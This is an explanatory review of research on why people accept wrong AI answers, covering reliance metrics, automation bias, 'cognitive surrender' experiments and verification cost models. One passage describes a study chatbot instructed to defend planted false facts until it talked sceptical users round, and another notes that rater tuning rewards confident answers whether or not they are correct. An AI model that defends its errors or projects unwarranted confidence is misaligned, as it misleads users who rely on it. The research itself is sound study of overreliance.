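# How users' acceptance of AI output depends on what is at stake and how closely they read it

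## From an AI answer to a decision: skepticism, checking and reliance

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, answer questions fluently, but some of what they write is untrue. A fabricated claim, or hallucination, is a plausible statement in AI output that has no basis in fact or in the source that should support it. Users often believe such claims and act on them. Researchers in psychology, human–computer interaction and aviation safety have studied when people do this, what leads them to check, and whether they take more care when a mistake would have serious consequences.

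In 2025, West Midlands Police used an intelligence report to help justify banning Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters from a match in Birmingham, England. The report said the club's most recent game in Britain was against West Ham on 9 November 2023. A member of the House of Lords, quoted in PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament*, said that the two clubs had never met and that West Ham played the Greek side Olympiakos that day. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that the chief constable repeatedly denied to parliament that the force used AI, then admitted that the match came from Copilot.

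The wording of that entry did not reveal the error, because it included an opponent, a date, a competition and a season, just as a true entry would. A language model composes false sentences by the same process as true ones, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that both come out in the same fluent and often confident language. Models also reproduce the outward form of expertise, including citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing. This is partly because developers tune models on the preferences of human raters, who often favor a confident response whether or not it is correct. Style is therefore a poor guide to truth, and a reader needs something else to catch the error, such as knowledge of the subject, a contradiction inside the answer, or another source.

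### Three steps that can come apart

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review research on how people handle wrong answers from AI, and distinguish between skepticism, verification and reliance. Skepticism is recognizing that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is checking the answer against another source or one's own work, which can still miss an error. Reliance is letting the answer determine one's own answer or decision.

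Skepticism, checking and reliance can each occur without the others. A traveler in a hurry doubts what an airline's chatbot wrote about refunds but books anyway without checking. Another traveler ignores the same answer because he dislikes chatbots, and is worse off if it was right. A bookkeeper checks every figure out of routine, without particularly doubting any of them. A student looks up a suspicious date on a website that has copied the same mistake, and becomes more confident in it. An analyst checks a report and finds an error an hour after sending it, too late to change the outcome.

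Blanchard and colleagues describe two kinds of skepticism. Output-based skepticism can start when something in the answer looks odd. Category-based skepticism can start when the user knows that errors are more common or more harmful in certain kinds of answers, such as citations or medical guidance. No study in their review varied the subject matter to test for category-based skepticism.

Most research examines only whether people end up relying on an AI answer. Of the 18 studies in the table Blanchard and colleagues compiled, all examine reliance, six examine verification and two examine skepticism. When a study that examines only reliance finds that people followed a wrong answer, they may never have doubted it, or doubted it and not checked, or checked and missed the error. A warning label might help people who never doubted the answer, but it would not help those who checked and missed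 the error. More skepticism also doesn't necessarily mean less reliance. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues that the review describes, an intervention that discredited AI as a source made people more skeptical of AI in general, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them about as much as before.

What people say about checking is also an uncertain guide to what they do. In the *Consumer AI survey April 2026* (2026) by F-Secure, which sells security products, 89.5% of respondents accepted full or partial responsibility for checking AI answers, but 70.1% reported that they check only sometimes, rarely or never. Both figures are self-reports, so they show a gap between what people think they ought to do and what they think they do, without measuring their behavior.

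Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act, so a person can rely on advice without trusting its source. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still best. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier findings that people accept AI advice despite reservations about the system. Researchers use the term "trust calibration" for how well a person's trust matches the AI's accuracy, overall and case by case.

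### Measuring reliance

Overreliance is following AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting correct output that would have improved the decision. To detect either, a researcher has to know what the person would have answered alone, so in most experiments the participant answers, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

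From such data Schemmer and colleagues compute two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the person changed to match correct advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met correct advice.
- Relative self-reliance = correct first answers that the person kept against wrong advice ÷ all correct first answers that met wrong advice.

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and a person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on each. They leave out all cases where the AI's advice matches the person's first answer. If someone answers "genuine", sees the advice "genuine" and keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether the AI influenced the decision.

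Take an invented participant who answers 100 yes-or-no questions, first alone and then with advice.

| First answer | AI advice | Questions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Her relative AI reliance is 18 ÷ 30, or 60%, and her relative self-reliance is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%. She got 60 answers right alone, the AI got 80, and she finished with 72.

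Definitions of overreliance differ on the last row. Raees and Papangelis describe a traditional view that counts all 16 wrong answers she shared with the AI. Ten of their 22 studies use it. Schemmer and colleagues count only the six where advice turned her away from a correct answer, since she had the other ten wrong before she saw the AI's advice.

Real participants in the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues behaved differently from this invented one. Two hundred people each judged whether sixteen hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who saw only the AI's advice had a relative AI reliance of 29.59% and a relative self-reliance of 71.87%; they mostly kept their first answer, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers interpreted the low AI reliance as severe underreliance, but generally deferring to the AI would have made these participants less accurate, because the researchers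 had chosen reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, while participants working alone were right 55.5% of the time.

A single measure of reliance can make an explanation look more helpful than it is. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led participants to take more good advice (higher relative AI reliance) than explanations based on features of the case did. But they also led participants to give up more of their own correct answers (lower relative self-reliance) than when they had no explanation.

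### Why a high rate of following proves little

Two common measures don't take correctness into account. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changes to the system's answer. The invented participant has an agreement fraction of 84% and a switch fraction of 60%, but neither number measures whether she followed the AI when it was correct.

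If she had copied the AI every time, her agreement fraction would have been 100%, her relative self-reliance zero, and she would have had 80 answers right instead of 72. Deferring to a system makes sense if it is usually correct and its errors can't be recognized. Schemmer and colleagues accept this for errors that follow no pattern, where a person should always follow either their own judgment or the AI's, whichever is better on average. Judging case by case helps only when some errors are recognizable.

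Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build their definition around this point. They define the reliance level as

γ = Pr[a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H],

where a is the final decision, y^AI the AI's recommendation and y^H the person's own first answer. In words, it is the probability that someone goes with the AI when the two differ. They compare this level with that of a rational decision-maker who has the same information. Someone who follows more often than that overrelies, and someone who follows less often underrelies.

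In the invented example, the participant followed the AI in 24 of 40 disagreements, so γ is 60%. If the details of each question always showed which answer was right, a rational decision-maker would follow the AI in 30 of the 40 and get 90 answers correct. If the details gave no indication, a rational decision-maker would follow it in all 40 and get 80 correct. In both cases she relied on the AI too little, although under the traditional view more than half of her 28 final errors count as overreliance. Guo and colleagues found the same contradiction in published experiments.

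Their framework also separates how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. Again assuming that the details settle every question, a person who followed the AI 24 times and always chose the right occasions would get 84 answers right. So of the 18 answers by which our participant fell short of the best possible score, she lost six by following the AI too seldom and twelve by following it on the wrong questions. Telling her to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would not recover those twelve.

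For these reasons, an experiment on overreliance has to control when the AI is wrong, usually by planting errors, and report results for right and wrong advice separately. A score that pools the two can hide how people respond to wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised one such score, appropriate reliance, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance, and the paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped anyone tell good advice from bad.

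Choosing how many errors to plant involves a trade-off. If half the advice is wrong, participants face a much worse system than the one they use at home, and they may learn to distrust it during the study. But if only a few answers are wrong, each participant provides little evidence about overreliance. The ratios also work better for questions with one right answer than for conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a chatbot user may accept one sentence of a reply, reject the next, and adopt the framing of the whole without noticing.

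### Three kinds of stakes

The stakes of a decision can be the user's own gain or loss, harm to other people, or having to answer for the result. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct decision, a small personal stake. The ban in Birmingham affected football supporters, who had no part in writing the intelligence report. The chief constable had to answer for it to members of parliament and to HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, which gathered about 200 documents and held 20 interviews. One interviewee told the inspectors that the error was "an AI hallucination", according to their interim report, as quoted by Commsrisk.

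Evidence about one kind of stake does not necessarily apply to the others. A bonus rewards only the correct answer. Someone who must justify a decision to a superior may check more carefully, but may also prefer the option that is easiest to defend, which can be an approved system's recommendation. Harm to others is hard to produce in a laboratory, so experimenters tend to describe it in writing, and participants who read about a possible death risk nothing themselves. It also matters who is tested. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, who do not risk the professional consequences that lawyers have faced after filing invented citations.

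### Fast thinking, effortful thinking and automation bias

Many explanations of overreliance draw on dual-process theory, the idea in psychology that thinking comes in two broad types. Fast thinking takes little effort and produces an immediate impression, for instance that a face looks angry. Effortful thinking goes through steps, as in multiplying 23 by 17, and people use it sparingly. Someone who reads an AI answer quickly may judge it by surface signs such as tone and layout, while someone who reads it with effort asks whether the content can be true. Depth of processing is the amount of effortful thought a reader gives to the content. People differ in how much they enjoy such thinking, which psychologists measure with a questionnaire on "need for cognition", and Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that those who score low are more likely to overrely. Still, we can't tell which kind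 of thinking led a user to accept an answer just from the fact that they accepted it, since they may have done so without thinking or after carefully concluding that the system is usually right.

Psychologists studied this problem well before chatbots. During the 1990s Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their collaborators studied computerized aids in aircraft cockpits, where software was taking over tasks such as planning fuel-efficient routes and detecting faults. They named the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing other information automation bias. In *Automation bias*, they tested professional pilots on flight scenarios that allowed two kinds of error: omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not announce it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence.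 Skitka's group later extended the work to written scenarios about a nuclear power plant.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes one of their experiments, which shows both errors. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map, and half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong directive, and students followed 3.92 of the six on average, even though the experimenters had told them that the aid could make mistakes and the gauges were always accurate.

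The students followed the aid even though they knew it could fail, so blind faith does not explain their behavior. They estimated its reliability at about 81%, when it was actually 94%, and followed it while giving most of their attention to the joystick. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it.

Checking a chatbot's answer is harder than what the students had to do. They could check a directive by glancing at a gauge on the same screen, and they knew the gauge was accurate. To check a paragraph, a chatbot's user must identify which claims might be false, find a source for each, and decide whether that source is more reliable than the chatbot.

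## Superficial reading and the acceptance of wrong answers

People often accept a chatbot's wrong answer without suspecting that it is wrong. Psychologists can explain why in some detail, but much of their evidence comes from research on persuasion and people's own first thoughts, not chatbots.

### How a wrong answer gets through

The Cognitive Reflection Test is a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Asked the price of the ball, many people think of 10 cents, which is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents.

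Someone working alone may notice that 10 cents doesn't add up, and try again. If she instead asks a chatbot before working on the problem, and it answers "10 cents" with a short explanation, she has no result of her own to compare it with. She judges the answer by its clear wording and confident tone. It sounds about right, so she feels no conflict and has no reason to add up the prices.

The elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, describes when people judge a message by surface signs. People who are willing and able to think about the message's content, which the theory calls "elaboration", take the "central route", and strong arguments persuade them more than weak ones. Others take the "peripheral route" and rely on cues such as a speaker's apparent expertise or the number of arguments, as Simply Psychology's *Elaboration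 Likelihood Model* explains. Chatbot answers are full of such cues. They often list several reasons, and Steven Shaw of the Wharton School, in an article by Wharton Executive Education (2026), describes AI as a confident expert on everything that "carries few markers of doubt".

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) tested the model on college students, who heard strong or weak arguments for a new exam from a source with high or low expertise. The students' attitudes depended mainly on the quality of the arguments when the proposal was personally relevant to them, and mainly on the expertise of the source when it was not. If people treat AI answers the same way, they should read more closely when the outcome affects them. Closer reading would help more with the bat-and-ball problem, where thinking is enough to expose the error, than with the invented football match in the West Midlands report,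 where nothing in the wording showed that the match was invented.

Research on the "feeling of rightness" examines whether people think further after reaching a first answer. In an experiment by Valerie Thompson and colleagues, which *Dunning-Kruger Effect* describes, participants gave the first answer that came to mind and rated how sure they were of it. The faster they answered, the surer they were. Such ratings also predict whether people keep thinking. The more compelling the first answer, the less likely people are to analyze it further, according to a summary of this work in *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions*.

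These experiments concern answers that people think of themselves, so applying them to AI answers is an inference. Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023), in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, varied how long it took participants to enter a response and found no effect on how right it felt. The feeling seems to depend on how quickly an answer comes to mind, and a chatbot's answer appears quickly on a screen without the user having thought of it. Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues, in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues*, also separate the speed of an answer from the ease of reading a text. Their first two experiments linked the feeling of rightness to speed, which is a different property from the ease of reading AI prose.

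An AI answer could also limit further thought by serving as an anchor, a first piece of information from which people adjust too little. Adjusting takes effort, and people tend to stop once they reach something plausible. Eigner and Händler (2024) suggest in *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making* that a chatbot's first reply works like this. They base this on a review of earlier research, including evidence that people who spend more time on an AI-assisted decision are less affected by the anchor.

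### "System 3" and cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026) argue in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that dual-process theory, which divides thinking into fast (System 1) and effortful (System 2), has become incomplete because it assumes that all thinking takes place in the brain. They add a System 3, which is automated reasoning in software that draws on large amounts of data and responds to the user. An answer from System 3 can arrive before the user has an intuition, or make effortful thinking seem unnecessary. It can also prompt effortful thinking if it contradicts what the user expects.

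Shaw and Nave distinguish two ways of using such a system. In cognitive offloading, a person hands over part of a task but keeps reasoning about the whole, like someone who uses a calculator while working out whether she can afford a house. In cognitive surrender, the person adopts the AI's answer as her own with minimal scrutiny. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and describes surrender as AI output replacing the user's judgment instead of supporting it. Shaw and Nave also allow for mixed cases, such as checking an answer and then adopting it, and for an "autopilot" in which the user passes on an answer without thinking about the question.

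They consider surrender broader than automation bias. They use "automation bias" for specific errors and "surrender" for a general disposition to let an AI do the reasoning. They accept that surrender can be sensible when the AI is more accurate than the user, so the term describes how someone arrived at an answer, which may be right or wrong.

None of the experiments compared the chatbot with a human adviser or a reference book, so they can't establish the theory's claim that AI advice works differently from other outside advice and needs a system of its own.

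### Experiments with a rigged chatbot

Study 1 gave 359 people in a university laboratory seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Of these people, 121 worked alone, and the other 238 had a ChatGPT assistant (GPT-4o) on the same screen that they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation either way.

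Participants opened the chatbot on 54.4% of the problems when it was set to be right and 52.8% when it was set to be wrong. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the researchers had not known how often people would consult the chatbot, and that they were struck by both how often people used it and how often they followed its answers.

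People working alone solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Although the chatbot was set to be wrong about half the time, its users rated their confidence at the end at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% among people who had worked alone. Chatbot users who had encountered more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, also found that access to AI raised confidence while accuracy fell.

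The 79.8% probably includes cases in which participants would have given the wrong answer without the chatbot, since it was the answer that intuition suggests. People working alone got more than half of the problems wrong. Shaw and Nave did not record what participants would have answered first, so the figure doesn't show how often the chatbot misled them. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is the better measure of harm, because the researchers assigned people to the two conditions at random.

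That fall of 14.3 percentage points is an average over all problems, including those where participants left the chatbot closed. If a closed chatbot made no difference, the whole loss comes from the 52.8% of problems where they opened it, or about 27 correct answers lost per 100 such problems. When participants opened the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it about 80 times in 100. In about 27 of those 80 cases they would otherwise have answered correctly, and in most of the others they would probably have been wrong anyway. By the same reasoning, opening the chatbot when it was right gained them about 46 correct answers per 100.

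### Did they read superficially?

Shaw and Nave infer surrender from the answers people gave. They pooled their three studies (1,372 participants) and looked at the cases in which someone opened the chatbot and its answer was wrong. They counted a case as surrender if the person followed the chatbot's answer, and as offloading if the person overrode it and answered correctly. Surrender made up 73.2% of the cases and offloading 19.7%. In the remaining 7.1%, the person rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one.

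The rule can misclassify people. Someone who studied the chatbot's explanation closely and found it convincing counts as surrendering, and so does someone who had thought of 10 cents before asking. Someone who already knew the puzzle and dismissed the chatbot's answer at a glance counts as offloading, even though she had delegated none of her thinking to it. When the chatbot was right, surrender and offloading lead to the same answer, so we can't distinguish them by looking at users' answers.

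Shaw and Nave expected surrender to show up in several ways, including few overrides, inflated confidence and shorter justifications. The first two studies report few overrides and inflated confidence, as expected. But both results would also fit people who read carefully and trusted the system too much. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to watch what people do or change how deeply they can think.

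### A 30-second limit

In Study 2, Shaw and Nave tried to limit how deeply some people could think by putting them under time pressure. If shallow processing causes surrender, people in a hurry should follow more wrong answers. They recruited 485 people, 138 through a university laboratory and 347 online. They gave 228 of them 30 seconds per problem and the other 257 as long as they wanted. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly placed problem, which measured unaided performance.

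| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed its correct answers | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed its wrong answers | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Correct on the problem without a chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Correct on problems with a chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |

The time limit impaired people's own thinking as intended, lowering their unaided accuracy by about 14 points. But it did not make them follow more wrong answers, and if anything they followed slightly fewer. They also followed fewer correct ones, perhaps because some ran out of time before entering an answer.

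Shaw and Nave report that time pressure increased surrender in their pooled analysis, which seems to contradict this. The odds of surrender relative to offloading roughly tripled, though the estimate is imprecise (odds ratio 3.19, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88), and most of that change came from a drop in offloading. Under time pressure, the share of successful overrides fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%, while the share of failed overrides rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%. Surrender itself rose by only about 4 points. People in a hurry rejected wrong answers nearly as often as before, but they more often failed to find the right one.

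This supports the shallow-processing account less strongly than the phrase "time pressure increased surrender" suggests. People may already have been reading so superficially without a time limit that hurrying them made little difference, or following the chatbot may not have depended much on depth of processing. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Time pressure hurt people less when they had correct advice. Shaw and Nave compared the 315 participants who opened the chatbot at least twice with the 170 who used it once or never. With only 30 seconds, the frequent users solved 71.3% of the problems on which the chatbot was right and 12.1% of those on which it was wrong. The people who rarely used it solved 34.0%, about the same as people with no chatbot. Participants chose how often to use the chatbot, so the comparison may partly reflect differences between the people.

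### Who follows wrong answers

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of whether participants followed wrong answers. In Study 1, each standard deviation increase in trust multiplied the odds of doing so by about 3.5. Participants who trusted AI more also opened the chatbot more often, and trust again predicted following wrong answers in Study 2. However, participants completed the trust questionnaire after the problems, so using the chatbot may have influenced their responses.

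Need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, is a more direct test of the shallow-processing account. In Study 1, participants who scored high on it were more accurate on the problems where the chatbot was set to be wrong, but they also opened the chatbot less often. Once participants had opened it, their need for cognition did not reliably predict whether they followed a wrong answer. Some of the high scorers' advantage may therefore have come from doing the problems themselves rather than from reading the chatbot's answers more carefully, and they may not have been much better at catching its errors.

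Study 2 also found no reliable link between need for cognition and following the chatbot. A link did appear in the larger pooled sample, where the odds of surrender rather than successful override fell by a little more than half with each additional standard deviation of need for cognition. As with time pressure, this measure counts only overrides that ended in the right answer, so it reflects skill at the puzzles as well as willingness to doubt the chatbot.

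Skill matters as well as attention. Shaw and Nave also gave participants a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In Study 1, people with higher scores were much less likely to follow a wrong answer once they had seen it, but in Study 2 the scores did not predict following. People who can solve the puzzle can compare their own answer with the chatbot's, while others may read its explanation just as attentively and find nothing wrong with it.

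### What people do on the screen

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, came closer to observing how people read. They recruited 77 people from two universities for three tasks with a chatbot based on GPT-4. Participants ranked 15 items by their importance for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarized a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers made the chatbot give a wrong ranking, 11 false details about the article and 20 false travel facts. For instance, its summary might state that sneezing flushes out cells, rather than the particulates mentioned in the article. They also instructed the chatbot to defend its errors if anyone objected.

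A browser extension recorded every click, scroll, keystroke, copy, paste and pause. For the summary and the trip, the researchers scored overreliance as the share of planted errors that ended up in a participant's work. For the ranking, they compared how well people did with and without the chatbot. Software then grouped similar 10- to 60-second stretches of activity, and the researchers examined which groups came from people with high or low overreliance scores.

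While planning the trip, heavy overreliers copied and pasted five or six times within a minute, often whole paragraphs without editing. People with low scores did so one to three times, and sometimes revised what they pasted. In the ranking task, some heavy overreliers switched between the chatbot and the task three or four times in ten seconds to look up items one by one. Those with low scores tended to read the chatbot's reply first and then rank the items themselves.

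The two groups also started the task differently. Participants with low scores often began by scrolling through the task page and pausing, which Liu and colleagues interpret as careful reading. Heavy overreliers never showed this pattern, and the researchers concluded that this group skipped the careful reading. One person with a low score recalled having "a rough outline in my mind" before turning to the chatbot. This fits the first step of the shallow-processing account, in which problems start when the AI's answer arrives before readers have formed their own.

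The scoring method partly produces the link between pasting and overreliance, though. Someone who pastes whole paragraphs carries over more planted errors than someone who pastes single sentences, even if both read with equal care. The researchers also told participants to use the chatbot and gave them 15 minutes per task, so some of the copying may have been to save time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that deadlines, low motivation and lack of expertise could produce the same patterns in the logs. In pilot tests, they asked participants to think aloud, but participants either fell silent or found that it added to their mental load. Instead, the researchers compared the logs with what participants wrote about their strategies after each task, which was sometimes vague.

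Some users in the logs accepted wrong answers after noticing a problem, which doesn't fit the idea that people accept them because they feel no conflict. In the ranking task, nine heavy overreliers paused for a long time and then typed, deleted and retyped follow-up questions to the chatbot. One question was "But there is no air on the moon?", a good objection to the false claim that matches are crucial there. But they were questioning the same chatbot that had made the error, and it defended its answers as instructed. One participant wrote that after a discussion of their disagreement, "it convinced me".

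These people were skeptical, but their checking failed because they asked the wrong source. Advice to read more carefully would not have helped them much. Liu and colleagues suggest that time pressure, weak motivation or the chatbot's persuasiveness may have kept them from looking elsewhere. A chatbot without such instructions might have admitted the mistake when challenged, so the experiment may exaggerate how often this kind of checking fails.

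### Fourteen seconds with an explanation

In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) measured how long people looked at what the AI wrote. Their 810 volunteers judged whether ten statements about food were facts or myths, such as the myth that pregnant women should eat for two. The researchers asked them to imagine the results would go into a pamphlet for a children's health organization. For each statement, participants could reveal ChatGPT's verdict and then, if they wished, an explanation of fewer than four sentences. ChatGPT was wrong about four of the ten statements, and the researchers warned participants that the AI might not always be accurate.

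Participants revealed the verdict for 30% of the statements and the explanation for 23%. After opening an explanation, they took an average of 14 seconds to give their final answer. That is enough time to read a few sentences and decide, but leaves little time to look anything up.

Before and after the task, participants also filled in a questionnaire about how they make decisions. One scale measured "buckpassing", the tendency to leave decisions to others, and another measured vigilance, the tendency to search thoroughly before deciding. People who scored high on buckpassing looked at the AI's verdict 33% of the time, compared with 25% for people who scored low. They also spent less time on the explanations, by 0.4 seconds for each point on a 12-point scale, while vigilant people spent 0.53 seconds more per point. Even between the two ends of either scale, the difference is only about five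 or six seconds.

Spending less time did not clearly lead to worse results. People high in buckpassing judged 68% of the statements correctly, compared with 71% for people low in it, and Mei and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between decision styles. The recorded time also includes thinking and distraction, so more time does not necessarily mean closer reading.

The gap in accuracy was much larger between cases where participants looked at the AI's verdict and cases where they didn't. When the verdict was wrong, participants judged 23% of the statements correctly if they looked at it and 57% if they didn't. When it was right, the figures were 90% and 84%. The 34-point gap for wrong verdicts doesn't measure the effect of looking alone, because some of those who saw a wrong verdict would have made the same mistake without it. Participants chose when to look, and they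 probably did so more often when they didn't know the answer. Those who rated their own knowledge of nutrition as above average looked less often than the rest.

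## When checking is worth the effort: a cost-benefit model

Some people who accept a wrong answer know it might be wrong but don't check it because checking seems like more trouble than it's worth. If this is the main reason people accept wrong answers, we would expect them to check more when a mistake would have worse consequences for them, and also when checking becomes easier.

The reasoning comes down to a simple rule. Checking is worthwhile if

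chance of an error × chance of catching it × value of correcting it > cost of checking.

Suppose a traveler asks a chatbot how large a bag she can take on board. One in ten of its answers is wrong, checking the airline's website would catch nine in ten of those errors, and an oversized bag costs $60 at the gate. Checking is then worth 0.1 × 0.9 × $60, or $5.40, so she should check unless she values the time and effort at more than that. If the chatbot were wrong only once in 200 answers, checking would be worth 27 cents, and she could reasonably skip it even though the fee is the same.

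### The model

In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) turn this rule into a model of a worker who chooses d, the probability that she hands a task to an AI, and s, the effort she puts into checking its output. Both run from 0 to 1. If she finds an error, she discards the AI's answer and does the task herself, though she may get it wrong too.

The detection function φ(s) gives the probability that she notices an error when there is one. It is zero without effort and rises as she tries harder, but each extra bit of effort adds less, because the obvious errors turn up first. Her net benefit from checking, which Huang and colleagues call the verification surplus, is

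Φ(s) = (1 − p_a)((b_W + l_W)p_w − C_w)φ(s) − C_v(s).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| p_a | Probability that the AI's answer is right | 0.65, then higher |
| p_w | Probability that the worker gets the task right herself | 0.75 |
| b_W | What she gains from a right result | 8 |
| l_W | What she loses from a wrong result | 6, then 60 |
| C_w | Cost to her of doing the task herself | 2.5 |
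| s | Her checking effort | She chooses it |
| φ(s) | Probability that she catches an error | 1 − 1/(1 + 2s) |
| C_v(s) | Cost to her of checking | s |

The formula has the same parts as the simple rule. The chance of an error is 1 − p_a, and the chance of catching it is φ(s). The large bracket is the value of catching it. Redoing the task costs her C_w and, with probability p_w, turns a loss of l_W into a gain of b_W. The last term is the cost of checking.

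She picks the effort that maximizes this surplus, then compares using the AI with doing the task by hand. In the basic model, her total benefit is linear in d, so a mixture is never better than both extremes. She therefore does everything herself, uses the AI and checks its output, or uses the AI without checking.

### A worked example

Most of the values in the following calculation come from an example in the paper, but the calculation itself does not. Gains, losses and costs are all measured in the same arbitrary units.

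Catching an error is worth (8 + 6) × 0.75 − 2.5, or 8 points. If the AI is right 65% of the time, the surplus from checking with effort s is 0.35 × 8 × φ(s) − s, where φ(s) is the share of the AI's errors the worker catches. The surplus is largest at an effort of about 0.68, where the gain from a little more effort equals the effort added. At that level, the worker catches about 58% of the errors.

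If the AI is right 95% of the time, the surplus is 0.4φ(s) − s. Even the first bit of effort, which is the most productive, gains her only 0.8 points for each point of effort, so her optimal effort is zero. But if a mistake loses her 60 points instead of 6, catching an error is worth 48.5 points, and her optimal effort at the same accuracy rises back to about 0.60.

| AI accuracy | Loss from a mistake | Best effort | AI errors caught | Uncaught errors per 100 tasks |
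|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 6 | 0.68 | 58% | 15 |
| 80% | 6 | 0.39 | 44% | 11 |
| 90% | 6 | 0.13 | 21% | 8 |
| 95% | 6 | 0 | 0% | 5 |
| 95% | 60 | 0.60 | 55% | 2 |
| 99% | 60 | 0 | 0% | 1 |

In this example, higher stakes lead to more checking unless the AI is reliable enough. At 99% accuracy, the worker again checks nothing, even with a loss of 60.

A worker facing a loss of 60 would lose points on average by doing the task by hand. Huang and colleagues exclude this case, so the example assumes that she can't refuse the task. The formula contains only the sum of the gain and the loss, so raising her gain from 8 to 62 and leaving the loss at 6 would produce the same effort without that assumption.

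### When checking stops suddenly

In the table, effort falls gradually as accuracy rises, reaching zero at about 94%. Huang and colleagues show that it can also stop abruptly. This can happen when checking is hard to start, for instance because the worker has to get access to a database before she can look anything up. They model this with a cost of √s, which rises steeply at first. With that cost and a loss of 6 in the worked example, the worker catches about half of the errors when the AI is 82% accurate and none when it is 83% accurate. A small amount of checking would not justify the effort of starting, so she does a substantial amount or none.

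People can also stop working carefully when they switch from doing a task by hand to using the AI. Suppose a worker does the task quickly, with effort equal to 1.4 points, but is poor at spotting the AI's errors, with φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 0.2s). If the AI is 64% accurate, she does every task herself and gets 75% right. If it is 66% accurate, she hands over every task, checks nothing, and gets 66% right. She still considers herself better off, because the effort she saves (1.4 points) outweighs the loss from the additional mistakes (about 1.3).

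These jumps depend on choices being all or nothing. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises faster the more a worker delegates, some workers delegate only part of their tasks, and the switch becomes more gradual.

### Better AI, less checking

When the AI in the worked example improves from 65% to 95% accuracy, it makes a seventh as many errors, but the number that get past the worker falls only to a third because she puts less effort into checking. She is still better off with the more accurate AI. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, however, Dell'Acqua argues that people can reduce their effort so much that a more accurate AI makes the combined result worse.

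His model concerns a recruiter who can accept an AI's assessment of a candidate or make the effort to find out the truth. She investigates only if the assessment leaves enough doubt. If the effort of investigating offsets a tenth of the value of a correct decision, she investigates a candidate whom the AI rates 80% likely to be good, but accepts one rated 95% without investigating. With a more precise AI, she accepts more candidates without investigating, and some of them are bad. The model exaggerates this danger because it assumes that investigating always reveals the truth, so a recruiter with a useless AI investigates every candidate and makes perfect decisions.

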